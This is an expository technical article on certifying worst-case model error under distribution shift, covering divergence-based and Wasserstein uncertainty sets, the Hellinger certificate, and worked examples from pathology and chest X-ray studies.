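# Worst-case performance guarantees under non-parametric distribution shift

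## What a worst-case guarantee under distribution shift claims

A worst-case performance guarantee under distribution shift is an upper limit on a model's average error that holds for every data distribution in a stated set, including distributions from which nobody has yet collected data. Developers usually test a model on held-out examples from the same collection as its training data, which gives a much weaker assurance because the score describes only that collection. In use, the data come from another hospital, a later year or a different camera. This change is called a distribution shift, and it can greatly reduce accuracy.

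In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets whose shifts arose in real data collection, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node slides from three hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a new hospital. Tumours were no rarer at the new hospital, since half the patches in each test set contain one, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Guessing would therefore score 50%. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) and measured 96.6% at the training hospitals, against 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies slide staining as the main difference between hospitals.

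### The general form

Write $P$ for the source distribution, from which the test data came, and $Q$ for the target distribution, which supplies the data in use. Each is a distribution over pairs $(X, Y)$ of an input and its correct answer, here a patch and its diagnosis. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction of the model $h$. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write the guarantee in a form that fits most of the field:

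$$\text{for every } Q \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(P,Q) \le \rho: \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(h(X),Y) \;\le\; C(\rho, P).$$

The uncertainty set, which operations researchers call the ambiguity set, contains every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of $P$. The bound $C(\rho,P)$ is called the certificate. Ideally it would equal the largest expected loss over this set, but that maximum is often too hard to compute, and then $C$ is larger than the maximum.

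The guarantee is a conditional statement of the form "if the target is in the set, then the loss is at most $C$", and $C$ is calculated without examining the target. A hospital that receives a certificate for $\rho = 0.1$ knows how badly the classifier can do on data within 0.1 of the source. The certificate doesn't establish whether the hospital's own slides are that close, so that requires separate evidence.

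The guarantee also concerns one fixed model, unlike the classical bounds of learning theory, which hold for a whole class of models at once. It covers a loss in performance whatever its cause. Koh and colleagues warn that a gap between two accuracies can mix the effect of the shift with a difference in difficulty, since the new site's data might be harder even for a model trained there. Separating the two matters to someone trying to repair the model, but a bound on the loss under $Q$ includes both.

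### Kinds of shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift** changes $p(x)$ and keeps $p(y \mid x)$. A laboratory stains its slides darker, but a pathologist would still give any particular patch the same diagnosis.
- **Label shift** changes $p(y)$ and keeps $p(x \mid y)$. The disease becomes rarer, and the diseased patients look as they did before.
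- **Conditional shift** changes $p(y \mid x)$. The same input now has a different answer, or a different probability of each answer.

Real shifts seldom fit just one of these categories. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and tested it on films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUC, the probability that the model scores a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it, fell from 0.802 to 0.717. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai films (34.2%) than in the NIH films (1.2%), but a pure label shift would have left the AUC unchanged because, as Weber and colleagues note, the AUC depends only on $p(x \mid y)$. Something else must have changed too. Conditional shift is one possible cause, because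 two different text-processing programs produced the labels from radiologists' reports and may have disagreed about similar films.

### Measuring the distance between source and target

The meaning of "within $\rho$" depends on the distance used. To illustrate all the common distances, suppose slides are either pale or dark, with 80% pale and 20% dark in the source and 50% of each in the target.

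The density ratio $w(z) = q(z)/p(z)$ is how common an outcome is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. For pale slides it is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and for dark slides $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. Multiplying each source loss by this ratio and averaging gives the target loss exactly, provided the source contains every outcome that the target does. If the model errs on 2% of pale slides and 20% of dark ones in both source and target, its overall error nearly doubles, from 5.6% on the source to 11% on the target, because dark slides are more common in the target.

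An f-divergence summarises the density ratio in one number, $D_f(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\, f(w(Z))$, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Total variation is the instance with $f(w) = \tfrac12 |w-1|$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey, define it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event $B$:

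$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)| = \tfrac12 \sum_z |p(z)-q(z)|.$$

In the example, the total variation distance is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3) = 0.3$. "The model is wrong" is an event, so the error rate can rise by at most this distance, which gives a first, crude certificate. For the tumour classifier, Vadlamani and colleagues measured 3.4% error at the training hospitals, so a radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 13.4%. The error at the worse of the two new hospitals was 32.7%. The certificate is still true because that hospital was outside the set, at a distance of at least 0.29 if sampling error is ignored.

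The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_z \left(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\right)^2}.$$

It is about 0.23 for the slides. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum, both here and in total variation.

The Wasserstein distance needs an extra ingredient, a distance $d$ between individual outcomes. It treats the source as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape it into the target:

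$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\gamma}\, d(Z,Z').$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all transport plans, which are the joint distributions with marginals $P$ and $Q$. Suppose a scanner records pale slides at brightness 150 and dark slides at 100. Turning the source into the target requires moving 30% of the mass by 50 units, so the distance is 15.

The same shift can be large under one distance and small under another. Suppose the proportions stay at 80 and 20 but a new scanner adds one unit to every reading, giving 151 and 101, values that never occurred in the source. Total variation and Hellinger distance are then both 1, their maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is only 1 unit of brightness, a fifteenth of its value for the change in proportions. The f-divergences measure how much two distributions overlap, regardless of how close the outcomes are to each other.

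Some f-divergences are even stricter and exclude any target that gives probability to something the source never produces. For such a target, the KL divergence, with $f(w) = w\log w - w + 1$, and the Pearson chi-squared divergence, with $f(w)=(w-1)^2$, are infinite, so no finite radius admits it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) considers this a defect because the set then leaves out too many relevant distributions. Total variation and Hellinger sets allow a limited share of new outcomes. At a total variation radius of 0.1, for example, up to a tenth of the target data can be anything. However, Kuhn and colleagues point out that researchers often add a condition that excludes new outcomes.

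### Parametric sets, and guarantees for single inputs

An uncertainty set can also be defined without a distance between distributions. An engineer worried about tilted slides could define the set as all rotations of up to 30 degrees. This set is parametric because a single number, the angle, describes every change in it, and the engineer can search it by trying angles. The resulting guarantee holds only for these rotations, so it doesn't cover a slide that is both tilted and paler.

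Non-parametric sets contain every distribution that meets a general condition such as $\mathrm{dist}(P,Q) \le \rho$, without specifying a formula for how the data change. A Hellinger set includes new stains, new patients and new labelling habits in any combination, as long as the total change is within the set's radius. The argument for this generality is that nobody has a formula for the difference between two hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand artificial image corruptions and still fail on shifts between real datasets.

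A guarantee that covers more kinds of shift is more pessimistic. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their Hellinger-set certificate against label shift also covers every other shift of the same size. Users who are confident that only class frequencies will change therefore get a worse bound than their situation warrants.

The guarantees treated here bound average error. A model can satisfy a 5% error bound while performing perfectly on most patients and failing completely on one in twenty, and the bound does not identify those patients. Research on certified adversarial robustness instead proves statements about single inputs, such as that no change to an image's pixels below a certain size alters the prediction. Even if this is proved for each image in a test set, the proof covers only small changes to those images and does not bound the error on a new hospital's slides.

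### How a correct guarantee can disappoint

A mathematically correct certificate can still fail in practice, for example because the sample misrepresents $P$. The formula for $C$ uses the true source distribution, but in practice only test examples from it are available. Weber and colleagues therefore widen the bound until it holds with a chosen probability, 99% in their experiments. Centring the uncertainty set on the sample itself does not work with the Hellinger distance. A finite sample is at distance 1 from every continuous distribution, so a set of any smaller radius around it would exclude a continuous $P$.

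Statistical corrections of this kind assume independent draws, but real test sets often contain fewer independent examples than their size suggests. The tumour benchmark has 33,560 test patches from the training hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that they come from 30 slides, the same 30 that supplied the training patches, and patches from one slide resemble each other. Strictly, the $P$ they represent is patches from those 30 slides, and accuracy on new slides from the same three hospitals might well be lower than 93.2%.

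A second danger is that the target distribution $Q$ lies outside the set, as in the calculation with radius 0.1. More source data cannot help, because the missing information is about $Q$. Under covariate shift, unlabelled target inputs would in principle be enough to estimate the Hellinger distance, but Weber and colleagues describe doing so for realistic data as largely an open problem.

The bound may also be too loose to use. At the extreme it is vacuous, such as a bound of 100% on the error rate. Looseness is hard to diagnose from experiments. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on a dataset of small photographs and a dataset of Yelp reviews. The observed losses all stayed within the certified limits, with a clear gap. They suggest that the random draws may have missed the worst case, in which case the bound could be nearly exact, or that the gap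 may arise because the set of distributions the bound covers includes much more than changes in class frequency.

A larger radius protects against more distant targets but loosens the bound, sometimes severely, as the chest X-rays show. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital system from a film. It recognised 99.95% of the NIH films and misidentified only 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The event that the network classifies a film as NIH therefore has very different probabilities at the two hospitals, which puts the total variation distance between the two sets of films at no less than about 0.999. If only the frequency of pneumonia had changed, the distance would have been 0.33. A total variation set large enough to contain the second hospital therefore contains almost every distribution, and its error bound is close to 100% for any model. Yet the measured AUC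 fell by only 0.085. The laterality labels printed on the films were among the features that identified the hospital, and a distance between distributions counts such differences in full, whether or not they affect the diagnosis.

### Origins and order of work

The idea began in inventory management, when Herbert Scarf asked in 1958 how much stock to order if only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn and colleagues credit him with pioneering distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which chooses a decision to minimise the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so Ben-Tal and others proposed in 2013 using sets of distributions within an adjustable radius of a reference distribution. Machine learning researchers later adopted these sets to train and certify models.

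To produce a certificate, an analyst first chooses a set of distributions, which should reflect how the data might change. A divergence suits shifts in which familiar cases may become more or less common, and a Wasserstein distance suits shifts in which the inputs themselves may move. The analyst then computes the bound, preferably as a curve over many radii, so that a user can see where it stops being informative. The analyst has to defend a particular radius only after this step. If the bound at that radius is too loose, extra assumptions or unlabelled target data may shrink the set. Finally, the analyst tests the certificate on shifts that really occurred, using labelled target data that played no part in the earlier choices.

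## Computing the bound when new data reweights old data

Suppose a hospital's patients become older on average over ten years, while patients of any given age look as they did before. The cases are familiar and only their proportions have changed. An f-divergence set suits this kind of shift because it describes a target by how much more or less common each source case has become. Because that factor is the density ratio $w(z)$, finding the worst target means finding the worst weights on the source losses. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, write the problem as

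$$\sup_{w \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]\le\rho.$$

The first constraint makes the reweighted source a probability distribution, and the second limits how unequal the weights can be.

Reweighting cannot make a zero probability positive, so this formulation cannot represent inputs that the source never produces. Some other sets of distributions can include such inputs. For example, a Hellinger set of radius $\rho$ allows them at most a share $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$ of the new data's probability, which is 2% at $\rho=0.1$ and 44% at $\rho=0.5$. The worst case assigns the maximum loss to this whole share, even if the new inputs closely resemble old ones.

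### The worst-case weights

There are infinitely many ways to choose the weights, but the problem reduces to a search over two numbers. The reduction uses the convex conjugate of $f$, defined as $f^*(s)=\sup_t\{st-f(t)\}$. This definition implies $st\le f(t)+f^*(s)$ for all $s$ and $t$. Take any $\lambda>0$ and any $\eta$, set $t=w(z)$ and $s=(\ell(z)-\eta)/\lambda$, multiply by $\lambda$ and average over the source. For every target in the set, the result is

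$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \eta+\lambda\rho+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

The right-hand side does not contain $w$, so an analyst can compute it from source losses alone. Minimising it over $\lambda$ and $\eta$ gives the dual form of the problem, and Zhou and Liu cite a 2017 result of Shapiro that this minimum equals the worst-case loss. Every choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ gives a valid upper bound, so stopping the minimisation early only makes the bound looser, whereas stopping a search over weights early would understate the worst case.

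*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) proves, for a general class of constraints, that the expected loss is maximized by weights that never decrease as the loss increases. The divergence determines how steeply the weights rise. In a KL set, they are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. In a chi-squared set, they grow linearly with the loss above a threshold and are zero below it. For total variation, Kuhn and colleagues report that the worst-case expected loss combines an average over the highest losses with the single largest loss. The worst-case distribution moves a share $\rho$ of the probability from the cases with the lowest losses to the case with the largest loss.

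For the chi-squared divergence the answer is often a simple formula. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss on the source. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mu=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)]\ \le\ \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma,$$

and some target reaches this limit as long as the radius is small enough for the required weights to stay non-negative. If two models have the same average loss, the one whose losses vary more has the higher bound, because reweighting has more variation to exploit.

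### Error rates need only two outcomes

The 0-1 loss depends only on whether the model gets a case right, so we can merge all the data into two groups, correct and wrong. The density ratio of a merged group is the average of the ratios within it, and because $f$ is convex, averaging the ratios cannot raise the average of $f$. The divergence between the merged distributions is therefore no larger than between the original ones. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds for any processing of the data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use this inequality to replace a set of distributions over inputs and labels with a set of distributions over a single model score. They then reduce the problem to two outcomes to find worst-case quantiles, which matter for prediction sets.

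If the error rate is $e$ on the source and $e'$ on the target, every target in the set must satisfy

$$e\,f\!\left(\frac{e'}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-e'}{1-e}\right)\le\rho.$$

The certificate is the largest $e'$ that meets this condition, and a binary search finds it quickly. Multiplying the probability of every misclassified case by $e'/e$ and that of every correctly classified case by $(1-e')/(1-e)$ gives a target in the set with error rate $e'$, so no smaller bound is valid for the whole set. For the chi-squared divergence, the solution is $e'=e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$, capped at 100%. Cauchois and colleagues write $2\rho$ in place of $\rho$, which is correct if the divergence is scaled by one half.

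The pale and dark slides from the previous section show how the choice of divergence affects the bound. When the proportion of dark slides rose from 20% to 50%, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 11%. For each divergence, the table gives the distance between the two distributions and the highest error rate in a set just large enough to contain the target.

| Measure | Distance from source to target | Highest error rate in the set |
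|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 35.6% |
| Hellinger | 0.23 | 28.3% |
| KL | 0.22 | 26.2% |
| Chi-squared | 0.56 | 22.8% |

All four certificates hold, but each is more than twice the actual error. They are pessimistic because the worst target in each set differs from the actual target, which has more dark slides. In the chi-squared set, the worst target makes every misclassified slide about four times as common, whether it is pale or dark. The actual shift mostly moved probability between slides that the model classifies correctly. If slides are grouped only by whether the model classifies them correctly, the total variation distance falls from 0.30 to 0.054, but an analyst without target labels cannot know this.

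### Deriving the Hellinger certificate

Weber and colleagues derive a closed formula for the bound that applies to any loss between 0 and a maximum $M$. They adapted a matrix method that quantum chemists use to bound the average value of a measurement.

The derivation begins by treating distributions as vectors. If $p$ is a probability density, then $\sqrt p$ has length 1, because its square integrates to 1. The inner product of two such vectors is

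$$\langle\sqrt p,\sqrt q\rangle=\int\sqrt{p\,q}=1-H^2(P,Q).$$

The Hellinger distance therefore corresponds to an angle between unit vectors, so a Hellinger set of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within the corresponding angle of the source.

Averages are inner products too. Let $g=M-\ell$ be the amount by which the loss falls short of its maximum, so that a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$ gives an upper bound on the target loss. The source average of $g$ is $\langle\sqrt p,\,g\sqrt p\rangle=M-\mu$, which we abbreviate to $m$. Write $c=1-H^2(P,Q)$, and consider the three vectors $\sqrt q$, $\sqrt p$ and $g\sqrt p$. Their Gram matrix, the table of all their inner products, is

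$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&c&x\\ c&1&m\\ x&m&m^2+\sigma^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\langle\sqrt q,\,g\sqrt p\rangle.$$

The source data determine $m$ and $\sigma$, and the radius limits $c$. Only $x$ remains unknown. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative, and here it equals $(1-c^2)\sigma^2-(x-cm)^2$. Hence

$$x\ \ge\ cm-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sigma.$$

The quantity $x$ mixes source and target, so one more step is needed to isolate the target. Since $g$ is non-negative, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $x^2\le m\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$. If the lower limit on $x$ is not negative, we can square it and divide by $m$ to obtain a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$. Setting $c=1-\rho^2$, its smallest value in the set, and converting back to the loss gives the certificate:

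$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ M-\frac{\left[(1-\rho^2)(M-\mu)-\rho\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\;\sigma\right]^2}{M-\mu}.$$

Weber and colleagues print the same bound in expanded form, as the source loss plus two terms that grow with the radius:

$$\mu+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\;\sigma+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M-\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\right].$$

The condition that the lower limit on $x$ is not negative puts a cap on the radius:

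$$\rho^2\ \le\ 1-\left[1+\frac{(M-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]^{-1/2}.$$

At the cap, the squared term is zero and the bound equals the maximum loss $M$. That bound is already vacuous, so users lose no information by stopping there.

As the radius shrinks to zero, the bound approaches the source loss $\mu$. For small radii the increase is about $2\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma$, so it depends on the loss mainly through its standard deviation. The formula is the tightest bound possible given only $M$, the mean and the variance, because for any mean and variance that a loss between 0 and $M$ can have, some loss with just two values, one of them $M$, reaches the bound exactly. An analyst who has the full list of source losses may get a tighter bound from the dual form.

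### A worked example for error rates

For the 0-1 loss, $M=1$, $\mu=e$ and $\sigma^2=e(1-e)$. The certificate then takes a simple form if we express the source error as an angle $a$ with $e=\sin^2 a$, and the radius as an angle $t$ with $\cos t=1-\rho^2$:

$$\text{worst error}=\sin^2(a+t),\qquad a+t\le 90^\circ.$$

This form also shows that the bound is exact. When the data are grouped into correct and wrong cases, the source is the vector $(\sqrt{1-e},\sqrt e)=(\cos a,\sin a)$ on a quarter circle. A target within the radius is at most an angle $t$ further round the circle, so its error is at most $\sin^2(a+t)$. Reweighting the two groups as above produces a target with this error.

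With a source error of 10%, $a$ is 18.4 degrees, and a radius of 0.1 gives $t=8.1$ degrees. The bound is then $\sin^2(26.5^\circ)$, or about 20%. The table repeats this calculation for other values. These figures are calculated from the formula and ignore sampling error. Weber and colleagues do not report them.

| Source error | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.2$ | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
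| 0% | 2% | 8% | 17% | 44% |
| 1% | 6% | 14% | 25% | 54% |
| 5% | 13% | 24% | 37% | 66% |
| 10% | 20% | 32% | 46% | 75% |
| 20% | 32% | 46% | 60% | 86% |

The bounds rise quickly with the radius. At a radius of 0.1, a model with 10% source error could have twice that error on the target, and a model with 1% source error could have nearly six times that error. For comparison, the tumour classifier's increase from 3.4% to 32.7% error at a new hospital implies a Hellinger distance of at least 0.30. The bounds for a model with no source error come entirely from the share of new inputs that the Hellinger set allows, because reweighting cannot make errors more common if there are none. A KL or chi-squared set would give this model a bound of zero.

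For error rates, the radius must satisfy $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt e$, where $e$ is the source error rate. At 10% source error, this gives $\rho\le0.83$. At the maximum radius, the set contains the distribution made up only of source cases that the model gets wrong, so the correct worst-case error rate is 100%.

### From a test set to a certificate

To allow for sampling error, Weber and colleagues replace the true mean and standard deviation of the loss with upper limits. For $n$ independent examples with sample mean $\hat\mu$ and sample standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, they use Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and an inequality of Maurer and Pontil for the standard deviation:

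$$\mu\le\hat\mu+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \sigma\le\hat\sigma+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Each limit fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, so both hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The certificate increases with both quantities, so the bound remains valid when the upper limits are inserted. The combined formula in Weber and colleagues' corollary appears to omit the allowance for error in the mean. At $\rho=0$ it reduces to the observed average loss, which cannot in general be an upper limit with 99% probability. Inserting the two limits directly into the main formula avoids this problem.

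Having a finite sample loosens the bound moderately. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of its test examples, the radius is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The bound is then 22% with 10,000 examples and 25% with 2,000, compared with 20% if the error rate were known exactly. Weber and colleagues mention that sharper inequalities could tighten the bound. This is easy for error rates, because the error rate determines the variance, which then needs no separate estimate. With an exact binomial limit on the error rate, the bounds fall to about 21% and 22%, so more data helps only a little. Nearly all of the gap between the observed 10% and the certified bound comes from the allowance for shift.

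### What has been certified at scale

To compute the certificate, an analyst runs the model once on the test set and records the losses. The method does not use the model's weights, gradients or architecture, so it works for a model available only through an interface. The loss must be bounded but need not be smooth, whereas certificates based on the Wasserstein distance usually require smoothness constants that are hard to compute for large networks.

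This simplicity allowed Weber and colleagues to certify EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They also certified DenseNet-121 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and two language models, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on 10,000 examples from the SNLI text dataset. They plot the 99% bounds against the radius and describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate at that scale. An error-rate bound meets that standard easily, because the formula gives less than 100% for any imperfect model until the radius reaches the cap. The more important advance is that a certificate can be computed at all for a network of this size, though its usefulness depends on the radius a user needs.

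The method extends to the AUC, which compares a random positive case with a random negative one. If the positive and negative distributions each shift by at most $\rho$, the distribution of independent pairs shifts by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. A radius of 0.1 for each class becomes 0.14 for pairs. A version of the theorem that bounds averages from below then gives a lower bound on the AUC. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.802 on films from its own hospital. At a radius of 0.1 per class, the formula guarantees only that the AUC is at least 0.62, again ignoring sampling error.

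*C-RAG* (2024) reuses the theorem for language models that retrieve documents before they answer, to bound the risk of their output when the data shift. This requires the mean and variance of a bounded loss on the source distribution, and the distance must stay below the cap.

### The price of covering other shifts

The Hellinger certificate is looser than necessary for a user who expects only a label shift, because it also covers every other shift of the same size. Weber and colleagues give no formula for how much looser it is, but a small example shows that the difference can be very large.

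Suppose two classes are equally common in the source, and the model errs on 5% of one and 15% of the other, for an overall error of 10%. Under a pure label shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the class frequencies. At a radius of 0.1, the harder class can grow from 50% to at most 64% of the data, which raises the error to 11.4%. The general certificate at this radius is 20%. At a radius of 0.3, the label-shift bound is 13.8% and the general certificate is 46%. Changing the class frequencies cannot raise the error above 15%, the error rate on the harder class, so most of the increase that the general certificate allows for cannot happen under label shift. The smaller bound, computed from the error rate of each class, is preferable for users who are confident that only the class frequencies will change. It no longer holds if the data within a class changes too.

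The general bound is exact for error rates, so a refinement has to change either the set of distributions or the quantity being bounded. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* changes the set by requiring the density ratio to follow a given ordering of the inputs, for example by rising with age. The worst-case distribution then cannot give inputs more weight just because their losses are high, and the bound falls if the losses do not follow the same ordering.

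*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) reweights whole clients instead of individual data points. In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, contribute to a model while keeping their data local. The paper considers shifts that make some clients more common and others less so. It bounds both the average risk and the full distribution of risk across clients, which shows how many could do badly. According to the paper, these bounds become impossible to improve as the number of clients and the amount of data from each increase, because an adversary could then choose a population on which the model performs exactly as badly as the bound allows.

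## Computing the bound when inputs can move

Reweighting the source data cannot represent the shift caused by a scanner that adds one unit of brightness to every slide, because none of that scanner's readings occur in the source data. A Wasserstein set can include this shift because it limits only how far examples move.

### What a move costs

To define the set, an analyst chooses a transport cost $c(z',z)$ for turning a source example $z$ into $z'$. This cost replaces $d$ in the definition of the Wasserstein distance and is usually a distance or a squared distance. Squaring penalizes one long move more than many short ones of the same total length. It also puts the radius in squared units, so a radius of 0.01 allows a root-mean-square movement of up to 0.1.

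An example includes a label, so the cost must cover label changes too. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make them infinitely expensive:

$$c\big((x',y'),(x,y)\big)=\begin{cases}\|x'-x\|^2 & \text{if } y'=y\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This simplifies the computation, but it excludes every target whose class frequencies differ from the source's. Since no example can change class, such a target is infinitely far away. For example, a hospital where the disease is even slightly rarer lies outside the set, however large the radius.

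The set also contains targets in which images no longer match their labels. An image of an 8 that moves far enough becomes an image of a 3, but keeps the label 8. Sinha and colleagues perturbed a handwritten 8 until their model classified it as a 3, and they describe such mistakes as reasonable to the human eye. At large radii, part of the certified loss comes from images on which the sensible answer counts as an error.

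The distance between inputs is harder to choose. Euclidean pixel distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. For a 32-by-32 colour photograph with values from 0 to 1, brightening the whole image by 0.1 moves it by 5.5 units. Changing every value in a 5-by-5 patch by 0.5 moves it by only 4.3, but could erase the one detail that determines the label. A radius large enough to allow the harmless change in lighting therefore also allows the change to the patch.

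The main alternative is distance in an embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before its final decision. An embedding may largely ignore brightness, but its distances depend on the network, and it is hard to say what change in a hospital or camera corresponds to a given distance.

### The Lipschitz bound

The simplest certificate needs only a limit on how fast the loss can change. Suppose that moving an input by one unit, with its label fixed, changes the loss by at most $L$, which is called a Lipschitz constant. Let the cost be the distance $d$, and let $\gamma$ be any transport plan that pairs source examples $Z$ with target examples $Z'$. Then

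$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell(Z')-\ell(Z)]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(Z,Z')].$$

This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, whose average distance is the Wasserstein distance. Every target within radius $\rho$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\mu+L\rho,$$

where $\mu$ is the source loss as before. With a source loss of 0.10, a constant of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the loss on the target is at most 0.15.

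The bound assumes that the loss rises at its steepest rate wherever an example moves, which is very pessimistic for a deep network. A common way to put an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant $L$ is to multiply the largest factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give 1,024, even if no real image is stretched nearly that much. Weber and colleagues cite a proof that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible in general, for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Error rates pose a different problem because the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

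### The dual form

A tighter bound takes account of where the loss is steep. Imagine an adversary who can move examples at a price of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The most that the adversary can gain from example $z$, after paying for the move, is

$$\phi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(z',z)\}.$$

By this definition, $\ell(z')\le\phi_\lambda(z)+\lambda\,c(z',z)$ for every pair of examples. Averaging over the cheapest transport plan gives, for every target in the set,

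$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda(Z)].$$

Sinha and colleagues prove that, for continuous losses and costs, the smallest value of the right-hand side over $\lambda\ge0$ equals the worst-case loss. The Lipschitz bound is the special case where the cost is the distance and $\lambda=L$. Moving an input then raises the loss by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, so $\phi_\lambda=\ell$ and the right-hand side is $\mu+L\rho$.

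Any $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, just as any choice of the two dual variables did for f-divergences. An f-divergence certificate needs only the source losses, but computing $\phi_\lambda$ requires a search over all possible inputs for each example. If that search stops before it finds the maximum, it underestimates $\phi_\lambda$, and the result may not be an upper bound.

### A worked example for error rates

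For the 0-1 loss, the adversary gains nothing by moving a misclassified example, and needs to move a correctly classified one only as far as the decision boundary. With a limited budget, it raises the error most by starting with the correctly classified examples nearest the boundary.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the source error is 5%, and the distances of the correctly classified examples from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each unit of distance then holds $0.95/2=0.475$ of the data. Moving every correct example within distance $t$ of the boundary adds $0.475\,t$ to the error rate and uses an average movement of

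$$\int_0^t 0.475\,s\,ds=0.2375\,t^2.$$

An average movement of 0.1 gives $t=\sqrt{0.1/0.2375}=0.65$. The added error is $0.475\times0.65=0.31$, for a total of about 36%. The dual form gives the same answer at $\lambda=1/0.65=1.54$. At this penalty per unit of movement, the penalty for moving an example 0.65 to the boundary equals the error gained.

| Average movement allowed | Farthest example moved | Worst-case error |
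|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 74% |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 100% |

The added error grows with the square root of the radius, so even a small radius can add a lot of error. Correctly classified examples are one unit from the boundary on average, yet moving examples by an average of a tenth of a unit can raise the error to seven times the source error.

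Most of this increase comes from allowing the adversary to concentrate the movement on some examples. If no example could move more than 0.1, as in research on adversarial robustness, only the examples within 0.1 of the boundary would be at risk, and the error would be at most 10%. Limiting the root-mean-square movement to 0.1 gives a bound of 24%. Lévy-Prokhorov sets, which matter for prediction sets, cap the movement of most examples and let a small share change arbitrarily.

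A finite penalty for changing labels would also affect the result if it were low, but a penalty above 0.65 makes no difference here because moving inputs causes errors with less of the budget. At a penalty of 0.2, the adversary would relabel as many examples more than 0.2 from the boundary as the budget allowed, and the worst-case error would rise to 60%.

To repeat this calculation for a real network, an analyst needs the distance from each test image to the nearest misclassified one. An attack that searches for that image may find one farther away, which would overstate the distance and make the error bound too low. A valid bound requires proven lower limits on these distances.

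### Certifying a smooth network

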